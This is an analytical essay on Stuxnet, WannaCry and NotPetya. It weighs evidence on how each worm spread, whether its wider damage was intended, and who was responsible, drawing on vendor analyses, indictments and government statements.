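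Stuxnet 0.5 could copy itself only through Siemens Step 7 project files, which people shared on removable drives or by email. It exploited no Windows flaws, and a computer became infected only if somebody opened an infected project in Step 7. It stopped infecting new computers on 4 July 2009. Its makers had compiled its successor twelve days earlier, on 22 June, so they had probably planned the handover.

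Later versions of Stuxnet used flaws in Windows to spread through local networks. From March 2010 they also had an exploit that let them run automatically from a removable drive. This made them far more visible, and antivirus companies would probably never have looked for the older version if the later ones had not turned up all over the world.

### Did the worm escape from Natanz?

In June 2012 David Sanger reported in the New York Times that American and Israeli agencies had built Stuxnet and then accidentally lost control of it. His account drew on 18 months of interviews with current and former American, European and Israeli officials, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2012), Sanger said that an Iranian engineer had connected a computer to a centrifuge, and an error in the code let the worm onto the computer. When the engineer later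 went online, the worm treated the whole internet as if it were the plant's network and began to spread. Sanger and his colleagues had first thought that officials released the worm on the internet hoping it would reach the plant, but the reporters concluded that they "had it backward".

This is inconsistent with the logs. In November 2014, when Zetter's book came out, O Murchu concluded from them that every infection in Symantec's samples had started outside Natanz (Grooten, 2014, *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*). Goodin, writing for Ars Technica, noted how far this departed from the popular story.

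Kaspersky traced the largest branch of the infection. The March 2010 version infected a computer at Behpajooh on 23 March. On 24 April it spread to a network that most likely belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which had a huge number of computers and dealt with dozens of other firms. By July the branch had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. The March version accounts for 69% of the infections in Symantec's samples, so transmission through this contractor and its customer explains most of the known spread without involving any engineer from Natanz.

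Sanger's explanation doesn't fit the code very well either. The worm spread through local networks, removable drives and Step 7 projects, not by scanning the internet for victims. Its makers had built it to spread this way even on ordinary office PCs, so it could have done so without any error in detecting its surroundings.

The logs deserve more weight on this point than officials' memories, since the worm wrote them automatically at each step and two rival companies traced its spread from them. A copy could also have left Natanz on a laptop and produced descendants that nobody recovered, but no recovered chain of infections begins there.

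Analysts disagree about whether the wider spread was a mistake. Kaspersky rejects the escape story, but it too writes of "errors or design flaws" and of attackers who lost control. Zetter told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers had become reckless and added too many ways to spread. Roel Schouwenberg, an antivirus researcher, told Computerworld in 2010 that he thought the first version had missed its target and its makers had then taken a calculated gamble on one that would spread more. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost the people who used to carry the code in, or that outside firms they could not reach ran the system that controlled the centrifuges' speed.

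The makers built in limits on the worm's spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after its third infection, spread by USB stopped after a set period (21 days, in one setting that Symantec describes), and the worm stopped installing itself after 24 June 2012. O Murchu told Computerworld that this made it clear the attackers wanted the worm to stay near its starting point. The limits are good evidence that the attackers didn't want infections in 155 countries, but much weaker evidence that they didn't expect any outside the target, because people who add such limits have presumably thought about the risk.

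The dates give a little evidence about whether the makers accepted the worm's spread. In the version of 14 April 2010, they moved back the date on which it would stop spreading by USB. That was ten days before the worm crossed from Behpajooh to the steelmaker, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that they had seen the outbreak and accepted it. But they, or someone working with them, then released the new version at three organisations between 26 April and 13 May. If they were following the reports that infected computers sent back, they might have known by then that the March version was spreading out of their control. Nobody outside the operation can say whether they were following those reports. The Symantec dossier says they may have regarded infections elsewhere as a necessary harm. If so, they foresaw and accepted the spread rather than recklessly risking it.

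### How the code first reached the plant

The five contractors were infected in 2009 and 2010, but Zetter dates the first infections at Natanz to late 2007. The computers there had no internet connection, so somebody had to bring the code in.

In 2019 Yahoo News reported that an Iranian engineer working for the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, had planted Stuxnet in an Iranian nuclear plant. The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program* attributes the story to four intelligence sources and says the Dutch recruited the engineer at the request of the CIA and Mossad, its Israeli counterpart. The sources were not sure how the engineer delivered the code. According to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole*, the engineer posed as a mechanic and either loaded it from a USB stick or infected a computer belonging to someone on the plant's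 staff.

In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant gave the courier a different name and nationality, identifying him as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai and whom the AIVD had recruited in 2005, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*. In this account, van Sabben installed the malware on a water pump. Malware researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen were among the experts who raised doubts about the report, and the exact method remains unconfirmed, according to OODA Loop's *Dutch engineer used water pump to get billion dollar Stuxnet malware*.

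In both accounts, a courier for Dutch intelligence entered the plant at about the right time. The accounts are consistent with the logs, which begin two years later and cover other versions. A courier would also fit with Stuxnet 0.5, which could barely spread by itself. However, the accounts differ on who the courier was, and neither is based on documents that outsiders can check.

If the Dutch newspaper is right, van Sabben released the code without knowing what it was for. Neither he nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation, according to Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024). Others doubt that the AIVD knew so little. The newspaper's report started a debate in the Netherlands about how much Dutch intelligence had known and what it had told ministers and parliament. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* argues that the Dutch services are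 unlikely to have acted independently.

### Many infections, little known damage

Zetter testified that Stuxnet sabotaged only the systems it was built for. This is believable for the speed attack, because few sites outside an enrichment plant could have met all the conditions of the target check. The owners of the other infected computers still had to find and remove the worm.

The disabled valve attack was less selective. Symantec found that when an engineer updated the program on any S7-417 controller from an infected computer, the worm wrote most of this routine to the controller without checking what the controller was running. The routine could not start, but if the controller had a data block numbered 8061, the worm could change three bytes in it and perhaps cause a fault. Symantec reports no case of this, but leftover code that no longer served the operation was still a hazard to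 uninvolved facilities.

The extent of the damage at Natanz is uncertain. The chair of the 2025 hearing cited a common figure, saying the worm had "reportedly" destroyed a thousand centrifuges. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and that the problems international inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could have had other causes. The IR-1 centrifuges were fragile and broke constantly. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 of them running and another 5,000 in stock.

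Langner thinks Stuxnet's makers wanted to wear the rotors out gradually and leave Iran's engineers baffled, not cause a spectacular failure. During the speed attack they left on the system that isolates broken centrifuges, though they could easily have disabled it. The code supports his reading of their aim, but his figure of about two years for the delay to Iran's programme is an estimate.

### Who made it?

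The code gave some idea of what sort of organisation had made it. Symantec guessed that five to ten core developers had worked on it for about six months, with more people for testing and management. They had exploits for four unpatched Windows flaws and signing certificates stolen from two companies. They also needed detailed plans of the plant and a copy of its equipment to test the attack on. Most researchers concluded that a government had paid for the work, but this evidence did not show which one.

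More specific clues were weak. For example, the worm would not install itself on a computer whose registry, the Windows settings database, contained the number 19790509. Read as a date, this is 9 May 1979, when a firing squad in Tehran executed Habib Elghanian, a prominent Iranian Jew. Symantec mentioned the coincidence but warned readers not to draw conclusions from it, since the number might be random and attackers have good reason to implicate someone else.

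McDonald and colleagues found that Stuxnet 0.5 and the later versions used code bases so unlike each other that different developers had probably worked on them. Langner suspects that the first team lost control of the project, and places the second team mainly in Maryland, an apparent reference to the National Security Agency.

The claim that the United States and Israel were responsible rests on what officials told journalists. Iran International noted in 2024 that neither government had ever acknowledged a part in the operation. When Congress held its hearing in 2025, CyberScoop still attributed the claim to "independent reports".

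The main source for who made Stuxnet is therefore the same reporting whose account of the escape the logs contradict. That reporting can still be reliable on authorship, because officials close to an operation would know which governments ran it but might have only a second-hand idea of how the worm got out. An accident at the plant would also be easier to admit than a decision to let the worm spread. The Dutch reports, by other journalists who spoke to intelligence sources, also point to American and Israeli agencies. Together with the technical evidence, this makes joint American and Israeli authorship very likely. It doesn't establish who approved the more aggressive versions of 2010, or what those people had heard about the computers outside Natanz.

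## Was WannaCry's global outbreak intended?

Unlike Stuxnet, WannaCry did not check for a specific target. It encrypted files on almost any computer where it ran, so its code does not indicate an intended victim. Its creators may have wanted worldwide disruption. They may instead have wanted money and lost control of the consequences, or they may have released the worm before they meant to.

### The outbreak of 12 May 2017

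In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows file sharing. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency (NSA) exploit for that flaw. On 9 May the security firm RiskSense published its own reconstruction of the exploit so that companies could test their systems. WannaCry broke out three days later, and analysts at BAE Systems concluded that its developers had probably copied some of RiskSense's code.

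*Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), a sworn FBI statement supporting charges against a North Korean programmer, describes how WannaCry spread. On a local network it worked out the range of addresses in use and tried each in turn. It also generated random internet addresses, and when one answered, it tried the neighbouring addresses too. A timer slowly moved the search to new ranges.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, registered the web address that stopped the worm, according to his *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). He had only hoped to collect data about the infections.

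The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) gives the official figures for the health service in England. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and related services. It locked 34 of them out of devices, and the other 46 reported disruption, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. (Official counts vary; Shields gives 37 infected trusts, and the British government has used 48.) The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Health officials counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at over 19,000. Five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere, though according to Shields the health service reported no harm to patients.

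The auditors found that the health service was not the specific target. The infected organisations had all failed to patch or replace vulnerable versions of Windows. Of the 34 trusts with locked devices, 29 were in either the North region or the Midlands and East region. Officials think the worm reached those regions early, before Hutchins registered the address.

### Three explanations

Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, gave the first explanation in December 2017, when he blamed North Korea for the attack. He thought it was "meant to cause havoc and destruction" and that the money was a side benefit (White House, *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack*, 2017).

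Others thought WannaCry was extortion that went wrong. According to an internal NSA assessment reported in the Concord Monitor in June 2017, it was apparently a flawed attempt to raise revenue for the North Korean regime.

Jake Williams, the founder of the security firm Rendition Infosec, had a third explanation. He argued in Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry* that the worm had escaped from a test environment before its developers were ready to use it.

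If the release was deliberate, the attackers intended to infect strangers' computers, because a function that searches random internet addresses has no other use. Infecting more computers also gives an extortionist more chances of being paid. The scale of the outbreak and the disruption to hospitals might still have gone beyond what the attackers wanted. Williams's account is the only one in which the release itself was unintended, and even then the developers presumably meant the worm to do something similar later.

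### The stop mechanism

Attackers who wanted only disruption had no obvious reason to build a kill switch into WannaCry. Extortionists worried about losing control of it, or developers running tests, would have had more reason to do so. But Williams argued that a real kill switch would have required a cryptographic reply that only the attackers could produce. North Korean programmers had used such checks before, whereas WannaCry stopped after any successful connection. Williams was "100 percent sure" that nobody had meant to release this version.

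Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that researchers often register the addresses that malware tries to contact, so somebody was bound to register this one eventually. An attacker who wanted to keep control of the worm would have been foolish to rely on the address.

WannaCry's developers may not have meant the unregistered web address as an off switch. According to Hackaday's *Global Cyber Attack Halted* (2017), further analysis suggested that the worm was testing whether it was running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer in which researchers study malware. Such set-ups often answer every web request to keep the malware running. Malware can therefore be written to quit if it gets a reply from an address that doesn't exist, because the reply probably means that someone is studying it. This would explain why the developers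 left the address unregistered. It would also make the mechanism useless as evidence of intent, since extortionists and saboteurs both want to frustrate analysts.

### The wallets and the takings

Ransomware usually gives each victim a separate Bitcoin address so that the attackers can see who has paid, but WannaCry used the same three addresses for everyone. By early August 2017, about 330 victims had paid a little over $140,000, or about $424 each, according to Shields. Even on the lower estimate of 200,000 infections, that is about one payment for every 600 infected computers.

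Bossert took the poor payment system as evidence that the attackers did not want much money, because otherwise they would have unlocked the computers of people who paid. But the malware included a decryption tool, and a researcher confirmed that it could recover files with the right key. Shields mentions anecdotal reports of victims who got their files back after sending the attackers proof of payment. If those reports are true, somebody was processing payments manually, which attackers interested only in destruction would have had no reason to do.

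The attackers also collected the ransoms, moving them to currency exchanges on 3 August and converting them to Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace. This contradicts emptywheel's *The Bankrupt Attribution of WannaCry* (2017), which argued that they made nothing because an exchange had blocked their accounts. The same post more convincingly criticizes Bossert for assuming that the attackers intended the attack to happen as it did, and for never explaining why a poor country short of foreign currency would pass up the money.

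### The earlier attacks

The best evidence of the attackers' intent comes from earlier attacks that few people noticed at the time. Symantec's *WannaCry ransomware attacks show strong links to Lazarus group* describes an early version of WannaCry that struck one organisation on 10 February 2017, infecting more than 100 computers within two minutes of the first infection. From 27 March, attackers used another version against at least five more organisations, with no apparent pattern of industry or country.

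The earlier versions of WannaCry could not spread across the internet. The attackers broke into a network, stole passwords and sent the ransomware to ranges of addresses they chose. At one organisation they paused for three days and later for two. They also stored the ransomware under a file name that kept it from running, and renamed it when they were ready. Symantec thought this was probably a precaution against starting it too early.

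The early attacks also used only a few Bitcoin wallets. That works when attackers have a handful of victims and know who they are, but not when a worm has hundreds of thousands of victims. Apart from a new way of spreading, the May version was almost the same program. The attackers also reused their ransom note. According to the files' metadata, someone spent 156 minutes editing the earlier note and four minutes editing the one for May.

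WannaCry looks like a small extortion scheme whose operators found a much better way to spread their ransomware and added it within days, without rebuilding the payment system. This explanation accounts for the shared wallets without assuming a laboratory accident. It also makes Williams's description of the worm as "version 0.0" misleading, because only the spreading part was new.

An accidental release can't be ruled out, because a worm released in a hurry and one that escaped would have nearly identical code. Someone using a North Korean internet address visited a RiskSense researcher's blog about the exploit on 10, 11 and 12 May. The developers may still have been working on the worm on 12 May, the day it broke out, or they may only have been following the news. Knowing which computer was infected first would be better evidence, but Shields does not identify it.

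The attackers most likely released WannaCry deliberately to make money. A premature release is plausible, and they are least likely to have aimed mainly to cause havoc. If the release was deliberate, they were at least negligent about hospitals, because ransomware had forced one English trust to cancel 2,800 appointments seven months earlier. They were reckless if any of them considered the risk to hospitals and went ahead anyway, but there is no public evidence of what they discussed.

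### Evidence of North Korean authorship

Investigators had to connect the May worm to the earlier versions, those versions to a known hacking group, and that group to North Korea.

The connection between the versions is very strong. They shared most of their code, and the FBI found no sign that the earlier versions' source code had been public. Their internal passwords were "wcry@123", "wcry@2016" and "WNcry@2ol7". The attackers also used the same uncommon test release of the Tor browser, which hides a user's location, to move the ransoms from the spring and May attacks.

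The group was Lazarus, researchers' name for the hackers behind the destructive attack on Sony Pictures in 2014 and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. The February version of WannaCry contained a distinctive table for disguising its traffic as an ordinary encrypted connection. Shields reports that malware found at Sony and at a bank in the Philippines contained the same table. Symantec found three Lazarus tools on the February victim's network. One of the programs that installed the spring version received commands through a computer in Saudi Arabia. In August 2015, the hackers had used the same computer to create an email account that they used to send malicious messages to banks in Bangladesh.

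The last connection relied on records that private companies could not obtain. The FBI used about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and found that people using North Korean internet addresses had repeatedly logged in to accounts involved in the attacks. A complaint unsealed in September 2018 charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer at the North Korean front company Chosun Expo.

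Some of the other clues were weak. FBI analysts thought the computer used to write the ransom notes might have been set to a time zone nine hours ahead of Greenwich. South Korea uses that zone, but North Korea had stopped using it in August 2015.

In February 2021 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Park and two others, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) identifies all three as members of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's military intelligence agency. It alleges only that the hackers "authored" WannaCry and does not specify who released it or who gave the order. Complaints and indictments require only probable cause, so neither document is a finding of guilt. Still, the code, shared computers and account records all point to the same group, and North Korean authorship is about as well established as it could be without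 a trial or confession.

### Objections to blaming North Korea

The security company Cybereason argued in May 2017 that the North Korean government was probably not responsible, and repeated this in December in *Breaking the mold*. One of its reasons was that North Korean hackers built all their own tools. But the February attackers had used a variant of Mimikatz, a widely available program for stealing passwords, alongside the Lazarus tools. Cybereason also thought that North Koreans out for money would not have removed their own code from a working version. However, that code disguised the malware's communications, and it may have been removed because the later versions used the Tor network instead.

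Beau Woods of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, objected that no native speaker had written the Korean ransom note, according to Fortune's *Experts Say It's 'Highly Likely' North Korea Was Behind the WannaCry Ransomware* (2017). The FBI later concluded that a non-native English speaker had probably drafted the notes in English. The Korean text may therefore have been a translation, in which case its mistakes are weak evidence about the author.

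Cybereason's political objections have held up better. WannaCry hit China and Russia especially hard, though North Korea depended on both for its internet connections and had few other allies. The outbreak also drew attention away from a successful North Korean missile test on 14 May. Nobody claimed responsibility, whereas in earlier destructive attacks the hackers had invented activist groups to take credit.

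These are good reasons to doubt that the leadership ordered a worldwide attack for political effect, and they still hold despite the later charges. They are weak reasons to doubt an extortion scheme or an accidental release. Cybereason considered a money-making scheme gone wrong but thought it very unlikely, partly because the payment system was so poor. The small attacks earlier in the year explain why the payment system was poor.

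It also described the fairly low infection rates in the United States, South Korea and Japan as strange. But Slammer also spread unevenly, even though it searched for targets at random, so low infection rates in some countries are not evidence that anyone meant to spare them.

### What governments said about the purpose

The United States and Britain both blamed North Korean hackers for WannaCry on 19 December 2017. British officials had seen the American analysis but described the attack's purpose differently. Bossert, speaking for the United States, called the attack "careless and reckless" and also said it was meant to cause havoc. Both descriptions could be true if the attackers wanted disruption and disregarded the danger to patients, but Bossert did not distinguish the two. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks* (2017) described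 hackers trying to get around sanctions, which implies they wanted money.

The Australian Government's *Attributing the 'WannaCry' ramsomware to North Korea* (2017) called WannaCry cybercrime the next day. Canada, New Zealand and Japan also joined the accusation against North Korea, and Denmark supported it, according to the NCSC's *UK supports US charges against North Korean cyber actors* (2021).

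| Account | Who was responsible | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NSA assessment, June 2017 (Concord Monitor) | Hackers suspected of working for North Korean military intelligence ("moderate confidence") | Apparently revenue |
| White House, December 2017 | Hackers directed by the North Korean government | Havoc and destruction |
| UK Foreign Office, December 2017 | Lazarus ("highly likely") | Getting around sanctions |
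| Australian Government, December 2017 | North Korea | Cybercrime |
| Complaint, 2018 (Shields) | Hackers working for the North Korean government | None given for WannaCry alone |
| U.S. Department of Justice, 2020 | Members of North Korean military intelligence | Listed under extortion |

The accounts agree much more closely on who created WannaCry than on why. American prosecutors eventually came closer to the British version than to Bossert's. Even then, the U.S. Secret Service's *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted* (2021) described the hackers' crimes as a whole as being "for revenge or financial gain".

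### Robert Graham's accident argument

Robert Graham, writing for Errata Security after the American announcement, accepted that hackers tied to North Korea were responsible but argued that this left the main questions open. Graham's argument has three premises:

1. People may release a worm on purpose, but they cannot predict its effects. Thirty years of experience show that worms are "always accidents", even when, like Slammer and Witty, they seem to have targets.
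2. Hackers who work for a government also do things on their own account, just as the CIA's foreign agents have done things the CIA did not order.
3. The American government published no evidence that North Korea intended these effects or directed the hackers.

Graham concluded that nobody outside government could tell whether WannaCry's harm was intended, whether North Korea had ordered the attack, or whether American officials knew the answers.

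The first premise is right that nobody could have predicted details such as which English hospitals would lose their computers, but "always" is too strong. Someone can poison a well deliberately without knowing who will drink from it. Similarly, WannaCry's payload was designed to encrypt strangers' files, so if its authors released it deliberately, they intended that harm even though they didn't choose the individual victims. Graham also calls NotPetya "less accidental" because its authors clearly wanted to disrupt Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with "always".

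The premise would be correct if it claimed only that the number and location of victims are poor evidence of what the creators of a worm that spreads at random wanted. Even this weaker claim undermines any inference that WannaCry's creators intended havoc because they caused it. Bossert partly conceded this when he told reporters that the map of infections reflected the quality of victims' defences, not the attackers' intent.

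Graham also compared WannaCry's harm to civilian deaths in a war where the attacker tries hard to avoid them. The comparison does not fit, because there is no sign that WannaCry's authors tried to spare anyone.

On the second premise, Graham seems to have been wrong about who the hackers were. He thought Lazarus was a group outside North Korea that the government merely supported, but prosecutors later described its members as employees of military intelligence who lived in North Korea and sometimes worked abroad. However, the indictment also alleges that the hackers at times acted for private gain, and Vikram Thakur, a technical director at Symantec, had suggested in May 2017 that they might have been moonlighting. Bossert replied to such doubts that everything in North Korea happens at its leaders' direction, but this is a general belief about the country and doesn't show who directed this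 attack.

The third premise was fair at the time. The legal scholar Eichensehr, in *Three Questions on the WannaCry Attribution to North Korea*, called the attribution the least supported that the United States had made to date. At the briefing, Bossert agreed with a reporter that the code alone would not show who had ordered the attack, and he did not answer a question about whether Kim Jong Un was involved. The complaint supplied the missing evidence of authorship nine months later, but neither it nor the indictment includes evidence of an order to release the worm.

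That gap affects how much blame the North Korean government deserves. The Cipher Brief considered three possibilities and argued that each would call for a very different response. If a second-rate state team was responsible, the government might have sponsored an attack that went wrong. If a capable team lost control of WannaCry during testing, the government had not meant to launch an attack. If the hackers were working for themselves, the government was not behind it.

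## Did NotPetya's authors mean to harm anyone outside Ukraine?

WannaCry attacked any vulnerable computer it could find on the internet. NotPetya's authors first targeted users of an accounting program that few people had reason to install unless they did business in Ukraine, so they clearly meant to do damage there. It is harder to establish what they expected to happen to foreign companies whose Ukrainian offices ran the program, or to other organisations whose networks were connected to those companies.

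### The poisoned update

M.E.Doc is a program for keeping accounts and sending tax returns to the Ukrainian government. Satter, Olsen and Bajak (2017) report in *Global cyberattack seems intent on havoc, not extortion* that only two companies supplied the tax software that Ukraine required. Researchers at the network company Cisco, quoted in iTnews' *Petya attackers expected to return via new vector*, said that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used M.E.Doc. Some multinationals with offices in the country also used it.

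The Slovak security company ESET (2017) examined all the M.E.Doc updates released that year. Three of them, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June, contained a backdoor, hidden code that lets an outsider control a computer. The backdoor communicated only with M.E.Doc's update server and hid stolen data in routine update checks, so a company monitoring its network traffic would have noticed little unusual.

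The backdoor also collected the official identification number that every organisation doing business in Ukraine must have. ESET considered this extremely important because the attackers could use the number to identify exactly which organisation was running each infected copy. An October 2020 U.S. indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers alleges that the attackers looked up some of the numbers to identify organisations that had downloaded a poisoned update.

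The attackers apparently first used the backdoor in M.E.Doc to spread ransomware on 18 May, but it infected few computers. ESET's explanation is that most customers had already installed an update without the backdoor, which M.E.Doc's developer had released the day before and the attackers had not expected.

The attack of 27 June was much more successful. According to the indictment, from 12:14 to 3:31 p.m. Moscow time the attackers redirected computers that were checking for M.E.Doc updates to a server in France, which sent them NotPetya. The requests included the organisations' identification numbers, so the attackers could have checked targets on their own server before sending anything. There is no public evidence that they used the numbers to spare anyone. Such a check could have excluded the Ukrainian office of a foreign shipping company, but not a foreign company connected to a Ukrainian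 supplier.

NotPetya struck the day before Constitution Day, a national holiday in Ukraine. The attackers had waited five or six days after releasing the last poisoned update, even though a clean update had spoiled their attempt in May. This suggests that they wanted that date, but the delay also gave more customers time to install the backdoor. The date slightly strengthens the evidence that Ukraine was the target, but it doesn't show whether the attackers also meant to harm anyone elsewhere.

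The choice of M.E.Doc is much better evidence that the attackers weren't seeking worldwide damage. If they had been, they would have looked for software with customers around the world. They could also have made NotPetya scan random internet addresses, as WannaCry had done very effectively six weeks earlier.

### From a Ukrainian office to a Pennsylvania hospital

Once NotPetya was on one computer, it tried to infect the rest of the network. It stole passwords from the computer's memory and used them to log in to other machines, where it copied and ran itself (Microsoft, 2017). It also carried WannaCry's exploit, EternalBlue, and a related one called EternalRomance. Microsoft's March patch fixed the flaws that both exploits used, but it didn't stop NotPetya from logging in with stolen passwords.

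A company could have patched every computer but one and still lost them all to NotPetya, if the unpatched one held an administrator's password. The assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018), was wrong to state that all the victims' machines had lacked the patch.

An ordinary infected computer searched only the 256 addresses in its own part of the network. A server that managed addresses for a whole organisation could give the worm a list of the other parts, which it then searched too. In a multinational, some of those parts might be in Denmark or India, and the worm could not detect that it had crossed a border. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that the malware had spread across national borders inside the networks of global organisations with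 Ukrainian offices.

NotPetya could spread to companies that had never installed M.E.Doc through their business partners. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, in a study for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, explain that some of these companies had permanent private connections to infected networks. One example in the indictment is Heritage Valley, a health system with two hospitals in western Pennsylvania, which was connected to the network of another organisation that already had the worm. NotPetya reached its first computer there at 7:23 a.m. local time, or 2:23 p.m. in Moscow. The attackers' server in France kept delivering the malware for another 68 minutes, though there is no evidence that the attackers knew it had reached Pennsylvania.

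ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks* quotes a Microsoft executive, Arsenault, who had "seconds" to decide what to do after learning that a supplier's device in Ukraine was infected. Microsoft disconnected the whole country from its network. Its staff saw immediately that a Ukrainian connection could endanger the rest of the company, and the attackers, who had spent more than two months inside M.E.Doc's systems, could have seen this too.

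The worm probably reached Russian companies through the same kinds of connection. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp list Rosneft, Russia's biggest oil producer, among the victims. *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (Meyer, 2018) reports that Russia's government pointed to the infected Russian computers when it denied responsibility. This defence is weak because nothing in Microsoft's description of the code suggests that it checked which country it was in. NotPetya's authors could have made it skip computers set to Russian, but many people in Ukraine also used Russian, so this would have spared many of the intended victims.

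### Did the authors try to limit the spread?

Two features limited NotPetya's spread. It did not search the wider internet, and it restarted each infected computer after 10 to 60 minutes, which ended that computer's search for new victims. Microsoft later concluded that the worm's limited reach appeared to be "by design", as Channel Post MEA reported.

That may be reading too much into the timer. NotPetya overwrote the code that starts a computer, and the new code ran only when the computer restarted, so the authors needed a restart anyway. They also had to delay it to give the worm time to spread. Like Stuxnet's limit on copies from a USB stick, the timer did not cap the total number of infections.

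The decision not to make the worm search the internet for targets is more informative. It fits a plan to wreck particular organisations from the inside. But it protected only companies with no connection to an infected network, and the authors made the worm very good at spreading through such connections.

### A ransom note with little behind it

NotPetya encrypted files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin. The first evidence that extortion was not its purpose is the payment system, which relied on one Bitcoin account and one email address. The email provider blocked the address almost immediately, and two days later the account had collected only about $10,000, according to Satter and colleagues. This evidence is not enough by itself, because WannaCry's payment system was also poor and its authors probably did want money.

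The damage to the disks is better evidence. The indictment alleges that the attackers could not have restored victims' files even if they had wanted to. ESET wrote, slightly less strongly, that the attackers had done everything they could to make recovery "very unlikely". ESET's caution is somewhat justified, because Microsoft found that the malware locked each disk's file key with the attackers' public key, as working ransomware does. But the malware also damaged the part of the disk that a computer needs to start. If it found one particular program running, it overwrote the disk's first ten sectors, which gains an extortionist nothing.

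The same hackers had used a ransom note before. SC Media's *TeleBots hacking group keeps busy under NonPetya, WannaCry smokescreen* describes their destructive attacks on Ukrainian institutions in December 2016, some of which came with a demand for 222 bitcoins, then about $250,000. Jake Williams believed that WannaCry had escaped from a test, but he had no doubt that NotPetya was released deliberately. He told Satter and colleagues that its ransomware component was "just a smokescreen (and a bad one)".

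The attackers also gave up valuable access to Ukrainian businesses. They could have used M.E.Doc to spy on most of them until someone noticed, but using it to destroy thousands of computers in one afternoon ensured its discovery. Cisco's researchers wrote that the attackers had "burned a significant capability", according to SecurityWeek. All this leaves no reasonable doubt that their purpose was destruction in Ukraine.

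### Where the damage fell

Microsoft first counted more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and found others in 64 more countries. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* reported that the company later put the worldwide total at fewer than 20,000, with over 70% in Ukraine. The Slovak researchers who found the backdoor had early on estimated Ukraine's share at about 80%.

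These percentages are much less reliable than they look. Maersk alone had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers (Paganini, 2018, *UK Foreign Office Minister blames Russia for NotPetya massive ransomware attack*), more than twice Microsoft's count worldwide. Maersk may have reinstalled some computers that the worm never reached, but Microsoft must have missed a great many, because a security company sees only the machines that report to it. Nobody knows whether it missed more in Ukraine or abroad.

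In Ukraine the worm disabled computers at banks, government agencies, supermarkets and railways. The country's cyber police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies, according to Cisco. Abroad, a few large companies bore most of the losses that have become public:

| Victim | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Maersk | Up to $300 million | Meyer |
| FedEx (its subsidiary TNT Express) | About $400 million | U.S. Department of Justice |
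| Merck | Up to $670 million | Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp |
| Heritage Valley | More than $2 million | U.S. Department of Justice |

The indictment gives a lower figure, over $500 million, for an unnamed large American drugmaker that is evidently Merck. Dollar figures also understate the harm to Heritage Valley, which lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week.

Most accounts of NotPetya put the total damage at $10 billion. The figure became famous in August 2018, when Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that it came from a White House assessment and that Tom Bossert, who had by then left office, had confirmed it. In its February 2018 statement, the White House had mentioned only "billions of dollars in damage". Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp repeat the higher figure as a White House estimate but cite a Treasury press release rather than the assessment itself.

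The $10 billion figure came from an official, and the government has not published its calculation, so outsiders cannot check what it included. The four losses in the table add up to about $1.4 billion, and Verdict reported an early tally of more than $1.2 billion. Losses to smaller victims, Ukrainian companies and customers whose goods were stuck in ports would add a good deal to that, but most of the remaining $8.6 billion must have been estimated. There is good evidence that the damage was in the billions, but not enough to confirm $10 billion.

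### Who was responsible?

Within days of the NotPetya attack, researchers suspected that Sandworm was responsible. This hacking group, which ESET calls TeleBots, had a long record of attacks on Ukraine. ESET (2018) added technical evidence by linking a new TeleBots backdoor to Industroyer, the malware that had cut off electricity in part of Kyiv in December 2016.

Similar code can mislead investigators, and the indictment alleges that Sandworm later exploited this by imitating the malware of North Korea's Lazarus group when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. But prosecutors also had evidence besides similar code. They identified Sandworm as Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and named the four officers who had written parts of NotPetya: Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin. They also knew that Andrienko and Pliskin had celebrated afterwards.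 Such details suggest access to the officers' messages or computers, though the indictment does not explain how prosecutors learned them.

It does not name anyone who ordered the attack either. It names nobody more senior than Pliskin, who led a team of developers. The British government was unusually open about why it held Russia's leaders responsible. *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* (UK Foreign Office, February 2018) explains that the National Cyber Security Centre had found the Russian military "almost certainly responsible", and that ministers held the Kremlin responsible because of that finding and "the broader context". The Australian Government (2018) was more cautious and blamed "Russian state sponsored actors".

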